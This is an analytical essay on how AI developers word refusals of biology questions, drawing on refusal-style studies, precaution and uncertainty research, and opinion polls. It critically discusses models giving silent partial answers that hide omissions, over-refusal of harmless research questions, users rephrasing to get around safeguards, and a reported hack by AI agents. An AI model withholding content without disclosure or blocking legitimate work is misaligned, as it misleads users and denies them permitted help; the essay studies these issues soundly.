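Developers may not learn this from their own tests. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), AI models acting as judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did. Zheng and colleagues examined six automated judges of the kind developers use in training. These judges often ranked partial answers last among the refusal styles, and several ranked bare refusals first when the user's motive was harmful. A company that uses such judges to choose its refusal style could easily end up with the one people like least.

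Votes and ratings measure only opinions, whereas *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) looked at whether refused users stop talking to the model. Because AI models are partly random, they can refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. The study compares such conversations, which gives something close to an experiment without running one.

Kireyev studied 15 models and got precise results in 13 cases, where a case is one model with one group of users. In seven of them, a refusal made people less likely to send another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, there was no clear effect. Kireyev compared similar requests because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does. For one model, Koala-13b, this adjustment shrank the drop in refused users' likelihood of continuing from 21 points to 3.

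Kireyev also compared short and long refusals from one version of GPT-4. Short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones by 9.6. This agrees with the experiments on explained refusals, although length is a crude measure of explanation and the comparison covered only one model.

Users who continue a conversation after a refusal haven't necessarily accepted it. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages that followed a refusal repeated the refused request or pushed it further. A developer that counts those users as retained customers would misread people who are trying to get around its safeguards. Most of the models in the study are also several years old, and the data come from two research-oriented services that attract enthusiasts and testers.

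### Refusals that blame the user

A refusal can criticise the user for making the request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how often models do this by sending 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorting the refusals by the reason given. A model might cite a lack of ability, its developer's rules, or the wrongness of the request. Most models mainly cited the wrongness of the request, and their refusals were strongly moral in tone. Models softened their refusals mostly by offering a safer alternative, and rarely by showing regard for the user's feelings.

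Li and colleagues worry that moral criticism in refusals may shame or provoke people. That is plausible, but they analysed only the text of the refusals and did not ask users to rate them. Pasch's figures don't show whether this worry is justified, because that study's category of ethical refusals includes polite ones. Li and colleagues also sent harmful requests, and moral criticism is less out of place in reply to those than in reply to a biologist's routine question.

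When a harmless request is refused, the wording matters for accuracy as well as politeness. If the developer blocks a whole category because it can't tell a few dangerous requests from many harmless ones, it will usually be wrong to tell a user that their request is harmful, but accurate to cite the developer's rule. Li and colleagues point out that a model can use rules to shift responsibility for a refusal onto somebody else. The developer can avoid this by writing the notice in its own name and admitting that it chose the rule.

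Trying to be charming or clever when refusing a request also carries risks. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) tested chatbots that challenged people's choices, which is a milder form of resistance than refusing. Some participants called the chatbot "snarky" or "rude", and one complained that it was not doing what they had asked.

Another approach is to ask about the user's purpose before refusing. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of refusals for creative writers, participants thought that such a question could make a refusal "gentler" and help them reflect, so the researchers designed a version in which the AI asks for the motive and then refuses. This may be harmless for creative writing, but in biology it would only appear to consult the user. A scientist who describes a vaccine project will reasonably assume that the description can affect the decision. If it has no effect on the classifier,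 the question may make the refusal feel fairer without making it fairer.

### The best-liked style hides what it leaves out

As Zheng and colleagues define them, partial answers do not disclose that anything is missing. This is a difficulty for developers, even though such answers look like the obvious way to keep both safeguards and customers. Zheng and colleagues write that a partial answer "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they refer to "an illusion of compliance". The instructions to GPT-4o prohibited any mention of refusing part of the request or of limits in the reply.

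Participants noticed that they were getting less. When they rated how far the chatbot had done what they asked, they scored partial answers 1.3 points below full ones and bare refusals 4.2 points below. But a reply could be vague for several reasons, and readers can't tell from a partial answer that the vagueness is intentional.

The transparency ratings show that users' impressions can be misleading. Participants rated partial answers slightly more transparent than explained refusals, by 0.16 points, which may well be chance. But a partial answer hides the fact that the chatbot is withholding something, as well as the reason, both of which an explained refusal states. The survey asked how transparent the reply "seemed" about what to disclose, so participants couldn't give a chatbot a lower rating for concealment they didn't know about.

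Giving a partial answer without saying so hardly matters for a joke or a recipe, but a scientist who relied on one would be in the same position as a scientist whose model had been silently downgraded. A developer that answered biology questions this way would probably get better ratings and fewer complaints, partly because users wouldn't know that anything had been left out. The reaction to the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 suggests how users may respond when they find out.

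OpenAI's "safe completions" also replace refusal with a limited answer. Li and colleagues summarise the idea as meeting the user's underlying need without providing the harmful details. They don't specify whether the model mentions what it has left out. If it does, the response is an open partial answer, and the high ratings in the experiment are not evidence for it because they were for a different style.

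Existing results give conflicting hints about how people might receive a partial answer that openly withholds something. The closest response Zheng and colleagues tested was redirection, which admits to withholding something and then offers other information. Users were much less satisfied with it than with the silent partial answer, by 1.3 points. But redirection also changes the subject, so openness may not have caused the drop. Pasch's 38% figure suggests that openness may do no harm, because those replies stated a concern and did no worse for it, although they also went on to complete the whole task.

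Researchers could test fairly cheaply how disclosing an omission affects users' ratings of an answer. They would write one limited answer to each question and show it to every participant, adding for half of them a sentence such as "I have left out the quantities and conditions for safety reasons." Any difference in ratings would be the effect of the disclosure. The researchers could then tell the other half what the answer had omitted and ask them to rate it again. If the answer had been rated higher without the disclosure but lost that advantage once participants learned of the omission, a developer would know that the higher ratings depended on users not finding out.

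Even if telling users that an answer is incomplete turns out to lower their satisfaction slightly, developers should still do it in biology, because a scientist has to know whether a protocol is complete to use it safely. A biologist whose request is restricted would still get more from an answer labeled as partial than from most refusals.

### Testing an explanation based on catastrophic risk

None of these studies set out to test the explanation AI developers need to give: that a harmless question was blocked because a very small number of similar ones might help someone cause an epidemic. Nahar and colleagues tested reasons involving missing or conflicting information, Zheng and colleagues used everyday topics, and Pasch grouped all ethical and safety reasons together. Research on precautionary messages about other hazards gives some indirect guidance, but those messages usually protect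 the person who reads them, while a blocked biologist is giving something up to protect other people.

Users' reactions to a refusal notice that mentions epidemics are hard to predict. Some who had asked about a soap-like plant compound would probably find the notice ridiculous, and it might make them angrier than a refusal with no reason given. Others might accept the refusal because the stakes sound so high, even when it was a mistake. An experiment would need to be able to detect both reactions.

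The participants should be working biologists using a model for their own research over several weeks. Both of the main experiments took people about a quarter of an hour, and a rating given seconds after reading a reply is a poor guide to whether someone will rely on a developer next month. Whenever the ordinary safeguards blocked a request, the software would show one of four notices, and each person would get the same type throughout:

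- a bare statement that the model can't help
- a general reason, such as that more capable models have stronger safeguards
- a specific reason, which names the blocked category and says that the request was probably harmless
- the specific reason together with the catastrophic risk, including how rare attackers are and how uncertain the developer is

The last notice might read: "Your question is very likely harmless. We block this category because a few answers in it could help someone start an epidemic, and we can't yet reliably tell which." Comparing it with the third notice would isolate the effect of mentioning the catastrophe.

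Independent specialists would then judge which blocks had been mistakes, without knowing which notice the user had seen. This step matters most because a good explanation should make people more willing to accept a justified block than a mistaken one. If the catastrophe notice made them equally willing to accept both, it would be working by frightening them, and a developer could use it to cover up a bad classifier.

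Researchers should ask separately whether people think the refusal was right, whether they think the company is entitled to impose it, and whether they will tolerate it. They should also check whether people can correctly state what the model withheld and why, since a notice that raises acceptance but leaves users misinformed has failed. The software could record what people do next, including whether they rephrase the question, appeal, or stop using the model for biology.

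Detecting a modest effect (a fifth of a standard deviation) with the usual 80% probability would take about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all. A university would struggle to recruit that many biologists whose requests had been blocked, but a large AI company probably wouldn't, since it already shows such notices to its users. Kireyev points out that companies can't easily experiment with refusals, because the comparison group would have to get answers to risky requests. A trial of the notices' wording avoids that problem because the safeguards still block the same requests.

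## Experiments on precautionary messages and stated uncertainty

For more than twenty years, health agencies have had to explain precautions against a possible but unproven danger from the radio waves of mobile phones and their masts, and psychologists have tested how people react. Most health authorities see no convincing evidence that these waves harm anyone at permitted levels, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes phone emissions as "possibly carcinogenic". *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018) cites a count in which authorities in 20 of 35 countries advised people to reduce their exposure. Germany's radiation protection office, for instance, suggests using a headset and keeping calls short.

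An agency that gives this advice is in much the same position as Anthropic was when it switched on the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. It acts because it can't rule out harm, and it has to explain that to the public without implying that it has found harm.

### Precautions that alarmed people

Many officials expected precautions to calm people down. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) pointed out that precautions could just as plausibly alarm people, who might take them as a sign that the danger was real. They found no earlier study that had tested this.

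In their first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck read a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for these emissions. Everyone read that the international body that recommends exposure limits considers them adequate. One group read nothing about further protection, and each of the other three read about one precaution: the body's own advice to keep exposure from phones as low as possible, a demand by local communities to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter where people spend long periods. Participants then rated how threatened they felt from 1 to 7.

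People who had read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who had not. The difference was similar for each precaution, although it narrowly missed statistical significance for the advice to minimise exposure. Before reading, the groups had rated other dangers, such as nuclear power and crime, similarly, so the text probably caused the difference. The effect was small. By the published statistics, the choice of text accounted for about 5% of the variation in how threatened people felt.

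Half of the participants also read that some scientists see substantial uncertainty about whether current protection is sufficient. That sentence changed neither their sense of threat nor their opinion of the science. Wiedemann and Schütz found this surprising, since uncertainty is the reason for taking a precaution, and wondered whether one sentence was too weak a test. People may instead judge a danger more by what officials do about it than by what scientists say.

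The second experiment, with 84 people, tested a different kind of precaution. Some participants read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. These participants had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health, even though Daniels and Sabin would probably approve of such a procedure. They also felt slightly more threatened, but the difference was not statistically significant.

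This result is fragile. The researchers tested three outcomes, and the result for trust (p = 0.021) would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level after a standard correction for three tests. The text also presented the local authorities as disagreeing with the international body, and readers may have lost trust because of that disagreement rather than the consultation. A study of 84 people in Innsbruck is not enough to conclude that a developer should avoid consulting biologists.

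### Larger studies and weaker effects

Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (*When precaution creates misunderstandings*, 2013) repeated the test with 3,902 students of the social sciences and humanities in nine countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and the Netherlands. Precautions still raised perceived risk in some cases, but the effects were weaker and less frequent than before, and they varied from country to country. The data did not support the hope that precautions reassure people.

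*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) pooled the existing experiments. Information about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of masts by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24). These effects are small. A randomly chosen person who had read about a precaution would be more worried than a randomly chosen person who had not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the information had no effect.

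Such a small change in worry may not affect people much in other ways. In one of Böhmert's experiments, with 298 students, those who read precautionary advice were no more anxious afterwards than those who read only basic information. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018) sat 137 people in front of a fake wireless router that emitted nothing. Those who had read official advice on reducing their exposure reported no more symptoms than the rest.

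Newer experiments with broader samples have found even less alarm. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tested 1,717 Australians in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* and could not reproduce the original effect. In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025) tested 1,448 people in Germany and Greece. Advice on using a phone more cautiously raised one of three measures of perceived risk, and only among the Germans. It did not lower trust in either country.

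In the largest of the recent studies, *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,169 Germans and Greeks to read one of three texts. The basic text said that there is no evidence of harm below the legal limits, although some scientific uncertainty remains. The second added advice on reducing exposure from one's own phone. The third also explained the difference between precaution, which applies when a danger is unproven, and prevention, which applies when it is established. The researchers hoped that this explanation would make the advice less alarming. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

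| Rating | Basic text | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if one takes no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger if one takes precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing one's own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |
| Consistency of the text | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.36 |

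Practical advice about precautions with phones did not change trust. With more than 700 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a drop of even a quarter of a point. The advice also had no clear effect on worry. It did lead people to see phones as more dangerous for someone who takes no precautions, which is a reasonable inference from advice to take them.

The explanation did not work as intended. People who read it were no calmer than those who got only the advice, and they saw more risk on all three measures than people who read the basic text. The effects were again small, with a difference in worry of 0.3 points. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have made people think harder about the subject, or that people may have taken its length as a sign of how serious the subject was. Participants spent about nine minutes on the survey with the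 longest text and about six and a half with the shortest.

The Australian study had a similar result. Some participants read why the authorities give the advice, which is to offer people who are already concerned a way to reduce their exposure. This made no difference. Others read a passage on why the precautions work, including how quickly exposure falls with distance. They believed more strongly in the precautions, but they also thought phones were more dangerous without them, by a third of a standard deviation. Here too, the passage was the longest text, so its length may have mattered more than its content.

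The recent studies gave advice about things people could do themselves, while the early ones mostly described what authorities did or ought to do. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues think this may explain why the newer results are milder, because practical advice gives people some control, while institutional measures can leave them feeling dependent on other people's decisions. Nobody has compared the two kinds directly. If the explanation is right, the newer results should not reassure developers much, because users can't choose whether to apply a biology block.

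### When more worry is a success

Radiation agencies count it as a failure if people become more worried, since the danger may not exist. A developer that restricts biology questions believes the danger does exist, and wants people to agree and accept the inconvenience. The two organisations can therefore judge the same result in opposite ways. In the Australian study, people who learned why the precautions work rated the danger without them as greater. This was an unwelcome side effect for the agency, but a developer would be pleased if users came to think that a model without safeguards was dangerous and that the safeguards helped.

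Boehmert and colleagues acknowledge that concern can be useful for getting people to protect themselves, and some evidence supports this. Böhmert describes a Swiss experiment by Cousin and Siegrist in which 54% of people who read a booklet with precautionary recommendations reported some change in their phone use over the next two weeks, compared with 35% of those whose booklet had none.

However, a developer shouldn't count every increase in perceived danger as a success. The participants in Innsbruck inferred from the precaution that masts were harmful, although they had received no new evidence of harm. If biologists do the same, a restriction will make a threat seem serious whether or not the developer has any evidence, and blocking more questions may make it seem more serious still. A developer should aim for people to believe in the threat in proportion to the evidence, and none of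 these experiments measured whether they did.

The experiments also did not measure whether people would accept a restriction. Someone can believe a danger is real and still think a particular measure is useless, or that someone else should bear the burden. An increase in concern that persuades people to use a headset, which is cheap and protects its wearer, might do much less to make them comply with a biology block, which protects other people.

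The two cases also differ in what is uncertain. Scientists don't know whether phone radiation harms anyone. Nobody doubts that epidemics do, but it is uncertain whether a model's answers would make one more likely. This spares the developer from having to persuade people that a familiar object might be harmful, but the message is harder to explain because readers have to follow several steps from a routine question to a disaster.

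Most participants were students or members of the public with no special knowledge of radiation. Biologists, by contrast, can judge for themselves how dangerous a question about saponin is, so they may be less likely to infer a threat from the restriction and more likely to conclude that the developer doesn't understand biology.

Finally, the developer has a financial interest in the product and keeps some of its evidence secret. The recent studies attributed their texts to a fictional radiation protection agency so that opinions of real agencies would not affect the results. In an earlier British focus group, quoted in the Australian study, one participant said of the authorities, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on". An agency that has published its evidence can deny this, but a developer that withholds some of its evidence can't truthfully do so.

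### A range or a vague admission

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) examined this worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. One group saw only the estimate. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 around an unemployment figure of 1,484,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

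*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test, run early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The estimate was that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. The table shows how average ratings differed from those of people who saw only the estimate.

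| Study and wording | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, range | −0.21 (may be chance) | +0.03 (may be chance) |
| Van der Bles and colleagues, vague statement | −1.01 | −0.36 |
| Kerr and colleagues, range | −0.15 | −0.06 (may be chance) |
| Kerr and colleagues, vague statement | −0.26 | −0.12 |

Vague statements of uncertainty lowered trust in the number more than ranges did. Only vague statements clearly lowered trust in its source, and that effect was modest and did not always occur. When Kerr and colleagues repeated the test with 2,309 people in Britain, using current and predicted COVID deaths, a vague statement lowered trust in the number but not in the source. A range lowered neither, even for a prediction of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081.

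People who learn that a risk estimate is uncertain should rely on it less, and a developer that published a shaky estimate should want them to. A greater worry is that users may lose trust in the developer itself, and then also doubt statements that it has good evidence for.

These experiments measured reactions to one text in an artificial setting, but a test on the BBC News website had similar results. Readers of a real article saw one of three versions: unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to an estimated 3.9%, or to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". About 1,500 of them then answered a few questions. Those who saw the range noticed that the figure was less certain, and they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

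Anthropic's "we can't rule it out" is closer to the vague statements than to the ranges, since it conveys doubt without indicating how much. The comparison is inexact because participants in the experiments saw an estimate followed by a qualification, while Anthropic gave no estimate. Still, the results suggest that a developer could quantify its uncertainty without losing much credibility, and that being vague about it is riskier.

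In a later experiment on unemployment figures, giving a range alone reduced trust in the figure, but giving a range with a best estimate did not measurably reduce it. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust either, mostly because people did not notice that it signalled uncertainty. A developer that writes "we estimate" has therefore not told most readers that it is unsure.

When van der Bles and colleagues used figures on migration to Britain, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the numbers and the civil servants less, whatever the wording. But stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from other people. Sceptical biologists may likewise distrust a developer's estimate from the start, but giving a range would probably not lower their trust much further.

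No statement of uncertainty increased trust in a number or its source in either of the studies by Kerr and colleagues, so developers probably wouldn't gain trust by admitting uncertainty. They should still admit it, because the uncertainty is real and users need to know about it.

These findings may not hold for uncertainty as large as that about AI and epidemics. The top of the COVID hospital range was about three and a half times the bottom. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the most worried quarter of forecasters put the chance of a very deadly epidemic at least 200 times higher than the least worried quarter did. People might see a range that wide as an admission of ignorance. They might also not grasp how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, it hardly changed how uncertain people thought the figure was, perhaps because they had nothing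 to compare the range with. A developer should therefore say in words that experts disagree enormously, and then give the figures.

### The same risk per question and per year

Putting a number on the risk raises another difficulty, because people respond differently to a small probability depending on the period it covers. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed this in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), the source of the seat-belt figure that Sunstein quotes. When people learned that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 4 million, only 10% said they would wear a seat belt. When others learned that the chance over a lifetime of driving, or about 40,000 trips, was about 1%, 39% said they would.

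The two figures describe the same danger, but the lifetime figure makes it easier to see what a policy of wearing a belt on all 40,000 trips achieves. The study recorded only what people said they would do, which is a poor guide to what they do in a car. This matters less for a developer that wants people to understand a restriction, because it is mainly interested in how they judge it.

A biology restriction allows an even wider choice of figures. The median forecast for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year. If all of this risk came from the 10 million biology requests in the earlier worked example, which greatly exaggerates one model's share, the average risk per request would be about 1 in 3 billion. A notice giving this figure would make the block look absurd. Over 50 years, the same yearly risk adds up to about 14%, and giving that figure instead would make answering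 any request look irresponsible.

All three figures come from the same forecast, so a developer can make the risk seem trivial or terrifying without saying anything false. The yearly figure is the fairest for explaining a restriction because it covers everyone the policy affects, and a year is about as long as a developer can expect its assessment of a model to last. The per-request figure is still useful for showing users that their own question is almost certainly harmless.

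Even the yearly figure measures the risk, not how much the restriction reduces it. A notice that cited only the 0.3% would suggest that the restriction removes the whole risk. The developer should add that it removes only part, and that nobody has measured how much.

### Alarms that are nearly always false

Blocked users also judge each notice by earlier ones. The best evidence on repeated false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which were false alarms in the period studied. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared places with higher and lower shares of false alarms, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected.

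The likely reason is that people who have sheltered several times for nothing are slower to shelter the next time. The study did not observe anyone's behaviour, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways the researchers could not fully account for. But the study measured deaths, which few studies of warnings do, and the effect was large.

Biology classifiers have a far worse record than tornado warnings. In the worked example, only one flag in about 10,500 was correct. People in tornado country also sometimes see a tornado, which reminds them why the warnings exist, whereas a biologist could be blocked every week for an entire career and never learn of a block that stopped an attack. A resident can ignore a siren, but the biologist can't ignore the block. The biologist may instead gradually stop believing that the developer's notices mean anything, and become less willing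 to report mistakes, apply for verified access or take the model's other warnings seriously, including those that protect the reader, such as a warning that a laboratory procedure gives off a toxic gas.

Wording can prevent some of this. If the notice cites the developer's rule without calling the question dangerous, a user blocked by mistake doesn't also receive a false warning.

### Wording for a refusal notice

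No experiment has tested a notice about AI and epidemics, so the wording that follows is an inference from research on phones, statistics, seat belts and tornadoes. For a question about how a virus infects cells, the notice might read:

"We restrict detailed questions about how viruses infect human cells. Yours is very likely harmless, as are about 9,990 of every 10,000 questions we block in this category (our estimates range from 9,900 to 9,999). We can't yet reliably identify the few that could help someone start an epidemic. You can ask for a general overview, apply for verified access or report this block as a mistake."

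The figures are invented, so a developer would have to replace them with its own. They are for false positives because a developer can estimate those but not the chance that an answer leads to an epidemic. They include a best estimate and a range, the format that harmed trust least.

The notice is short because longer explanations made people more worried about phones without making them more trusting. It still gives a specific reason, since people resent a refusal less when it is explained. The options at the end are based on the German and Greek study, in which practical advice made people more confident that they could do something about their exposure. The notice should include only options the reader can use. Offering verified access to a doctoral student who can't qualify for it would be worse than leaving it out.

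The notice could link to the yearly risk for users who want it: "Forecasters typically put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at about 0.3% a year, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Our restrictions can remove only part of this risk, and we don't know how much." Users would then not see a frightening number every time they ask about a topic like cell membranes.

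The notice admits that almost every block is a mistake, and the effect of this admission is the least certain part of the notice. The admission is accurate and avoids accusing the user. But some biologists may read that 9,990 of every 10,000 blocked questions are harmless and reasonably conclude that the developer should stop blocking them.

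## What surveys say about public support for caution

A developer whose notice doesn't convince biologists can still cite opinion polls, because most Americans want AI companies to be more careful. In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development. 64% thought it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Polls earlier in the year had similar results (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026; Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*).

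| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026, registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026, adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, adults | 64% | about 25% | 8% | – |

The first column hardly changes, even though the three polls worded the question differently and there was alarming news during the year, such as the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The other columns vary more, perhaps because many of Pew's respondents chose "not sure" when they might otherwise have said the pace was about right.

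Poll results on catastrophe depend more on the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews with 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives the exact question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance at 1% could sensibly answer "very concerned", so the total of 73% is weak evidence of how likely people think the threat is.

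A poll that did ask about likelihood got a much lower figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left it out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a person can fear extinction and still worry more about this month's rent. But the result is a reason not to treat concern in a poll as willingness to give something up.

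Most of these questions are about AI in general, while a biology restriction is aimed at people who misuse it. In a Quinnipiac poll, more Americans were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting by themselves (33%). Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll published by a campaign group, came closer to the biological threat by asking whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of the 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Because the question combined weapons with blackmail, the results don't show how many of the 63% had an epidemic in mind.

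Some polls also make agreement too easy. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed with three statements about controlling AI. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 82% thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Support for the second demand was only four points lower, even though it could halt the main project of several large companies. Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and these answers probably reflect a general mood more than a view on either policy.

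Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random, excluding polls that anyone can sign up to take, and all five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

### Different moods in different countries

The American figures do not represent global opinion. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more excited about products that use AI and more likely to think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

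Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide and that the same people often feel both, so excitement among people in Asia and Latin America doesn't mean that they oppose restrictions. Someone can be keen to use a model at work and also want its maker to keep it from helping a terrorist. Still, an American company that applies one biology rule everywhere can't defend it to a virologist in Brazil by citing a Quinnipiac poll of Americans.

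People's trust in their own government to regulate AI also varies by country. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI research institute, reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to do this responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest figure it lists is Singapore's, at 81%. According to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, a Pew survey of 25 countries found higher trust among Americans, at 44%, but this was still below the median of 55%.

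### Caution without trust in the companies

Most Americans who want caution do not trust AI companies to provide it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45% who had none. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

People are suspicious even when AI companies ask for regulation. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 adults. Only 9% thought the companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Verasight also found that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. A developer that withholds its evidence is therefore asking people to trust it when most say they don't.

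When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 61% chose some part of government, whether state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). The technology industry was the most common single answer at 28%, but the question split government into three options, so the industry's lead doesn't show that voters preferred it to government.

The order also changes when a poll offers scientific bodies as an option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how it develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and AI companies came fourth.

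Although the public prefers the government to the companies, many people lack confidence in it. In the January Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said they trusted neither party to handle AI well. This may be why support for independent standards is so high. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet them, even if that slowed development, and 9% would not.

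That 86% is probably the figure a developer would most like to quote in defence of its biology blocks, but it concerns a rule that outsiders impose on companies, not one that a company imposes on its users. Someone who supports independent standards might see a biology block as responsible behaviour, or as a company appointing itself judge of what scientists may ask. An independent standard could even limit how many harmless questions a classifier may block. The polls are good evidence that the public wants somebody to guard against catastrophe, but they are closer to evidence against a company's right to decide by itself what to block.

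### A cost that falls on someone else

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between safety and speed. According to Gallup, 80% of US adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. Among Democrats, 88% favored keeping the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. In the December poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of China.

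Most respondents already think AI is developing too fast, so for them "even if it slows down AI development" describes a second benefit rather than a drawback. Falling behind China is a more serious drawback, and 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead. But according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), it is unclear how they would rank staying ahead against safety. Falling behind would also harm the country as a whole, without disrupting any respondent's own work.

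Biology restrictions might also slow scientific advances the public wants. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would like AI development to slow down but not stop, and that they are optimistic about the scientific advances it may bring. These views conflict when a safeguard gets in the way of one of those advances.

Support can fall quickly when a question includes a personal cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would raise their energy bill by $5 a month, and to 12% at $50 a month. The $5 increase removed more than a third of the supporters, and an increase ten times as large removed only about half of the rest. For many people, having to pay anything seems to have mattered more than the amount.

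Attitudes toward a data center are a poor guide to attitudes toward a safety rule, and support for the data center was weak to begin with. People may accept a personal drawback more readily when they get protection from an epidemic in return. The comparison does not predict how far support for a biology restriction would fall, but it is a good reason not to assume that support would stay at 86% if the question mentioned a personal drawback.

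Most respondents have also never had a safety restriction block their work, as some biologists have. Search and work are the most common uses of chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and about one American adult in four uses a chatbot every day. Few of those people ask how a virus enters a cell. If one adult in 500 did biological research (an invented figure), the AP-NORC sample would include about four such people. If all four changed their answers, the result would move by about 0.2 percentage points, far less than the poll's 2.9-point margin of error.

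National polls could therefore show overwhelming support for a restriction that every biologist in the country rejects. The majority's view still counts, since an epidemic would threaten everyone. But the majority is supporting a precaution that mainly burdens other people, and its support can't show that those people accept it. The experiments on refusals found that even people who encounter refusals can approve of them in principle and dislike nearly every one they get.

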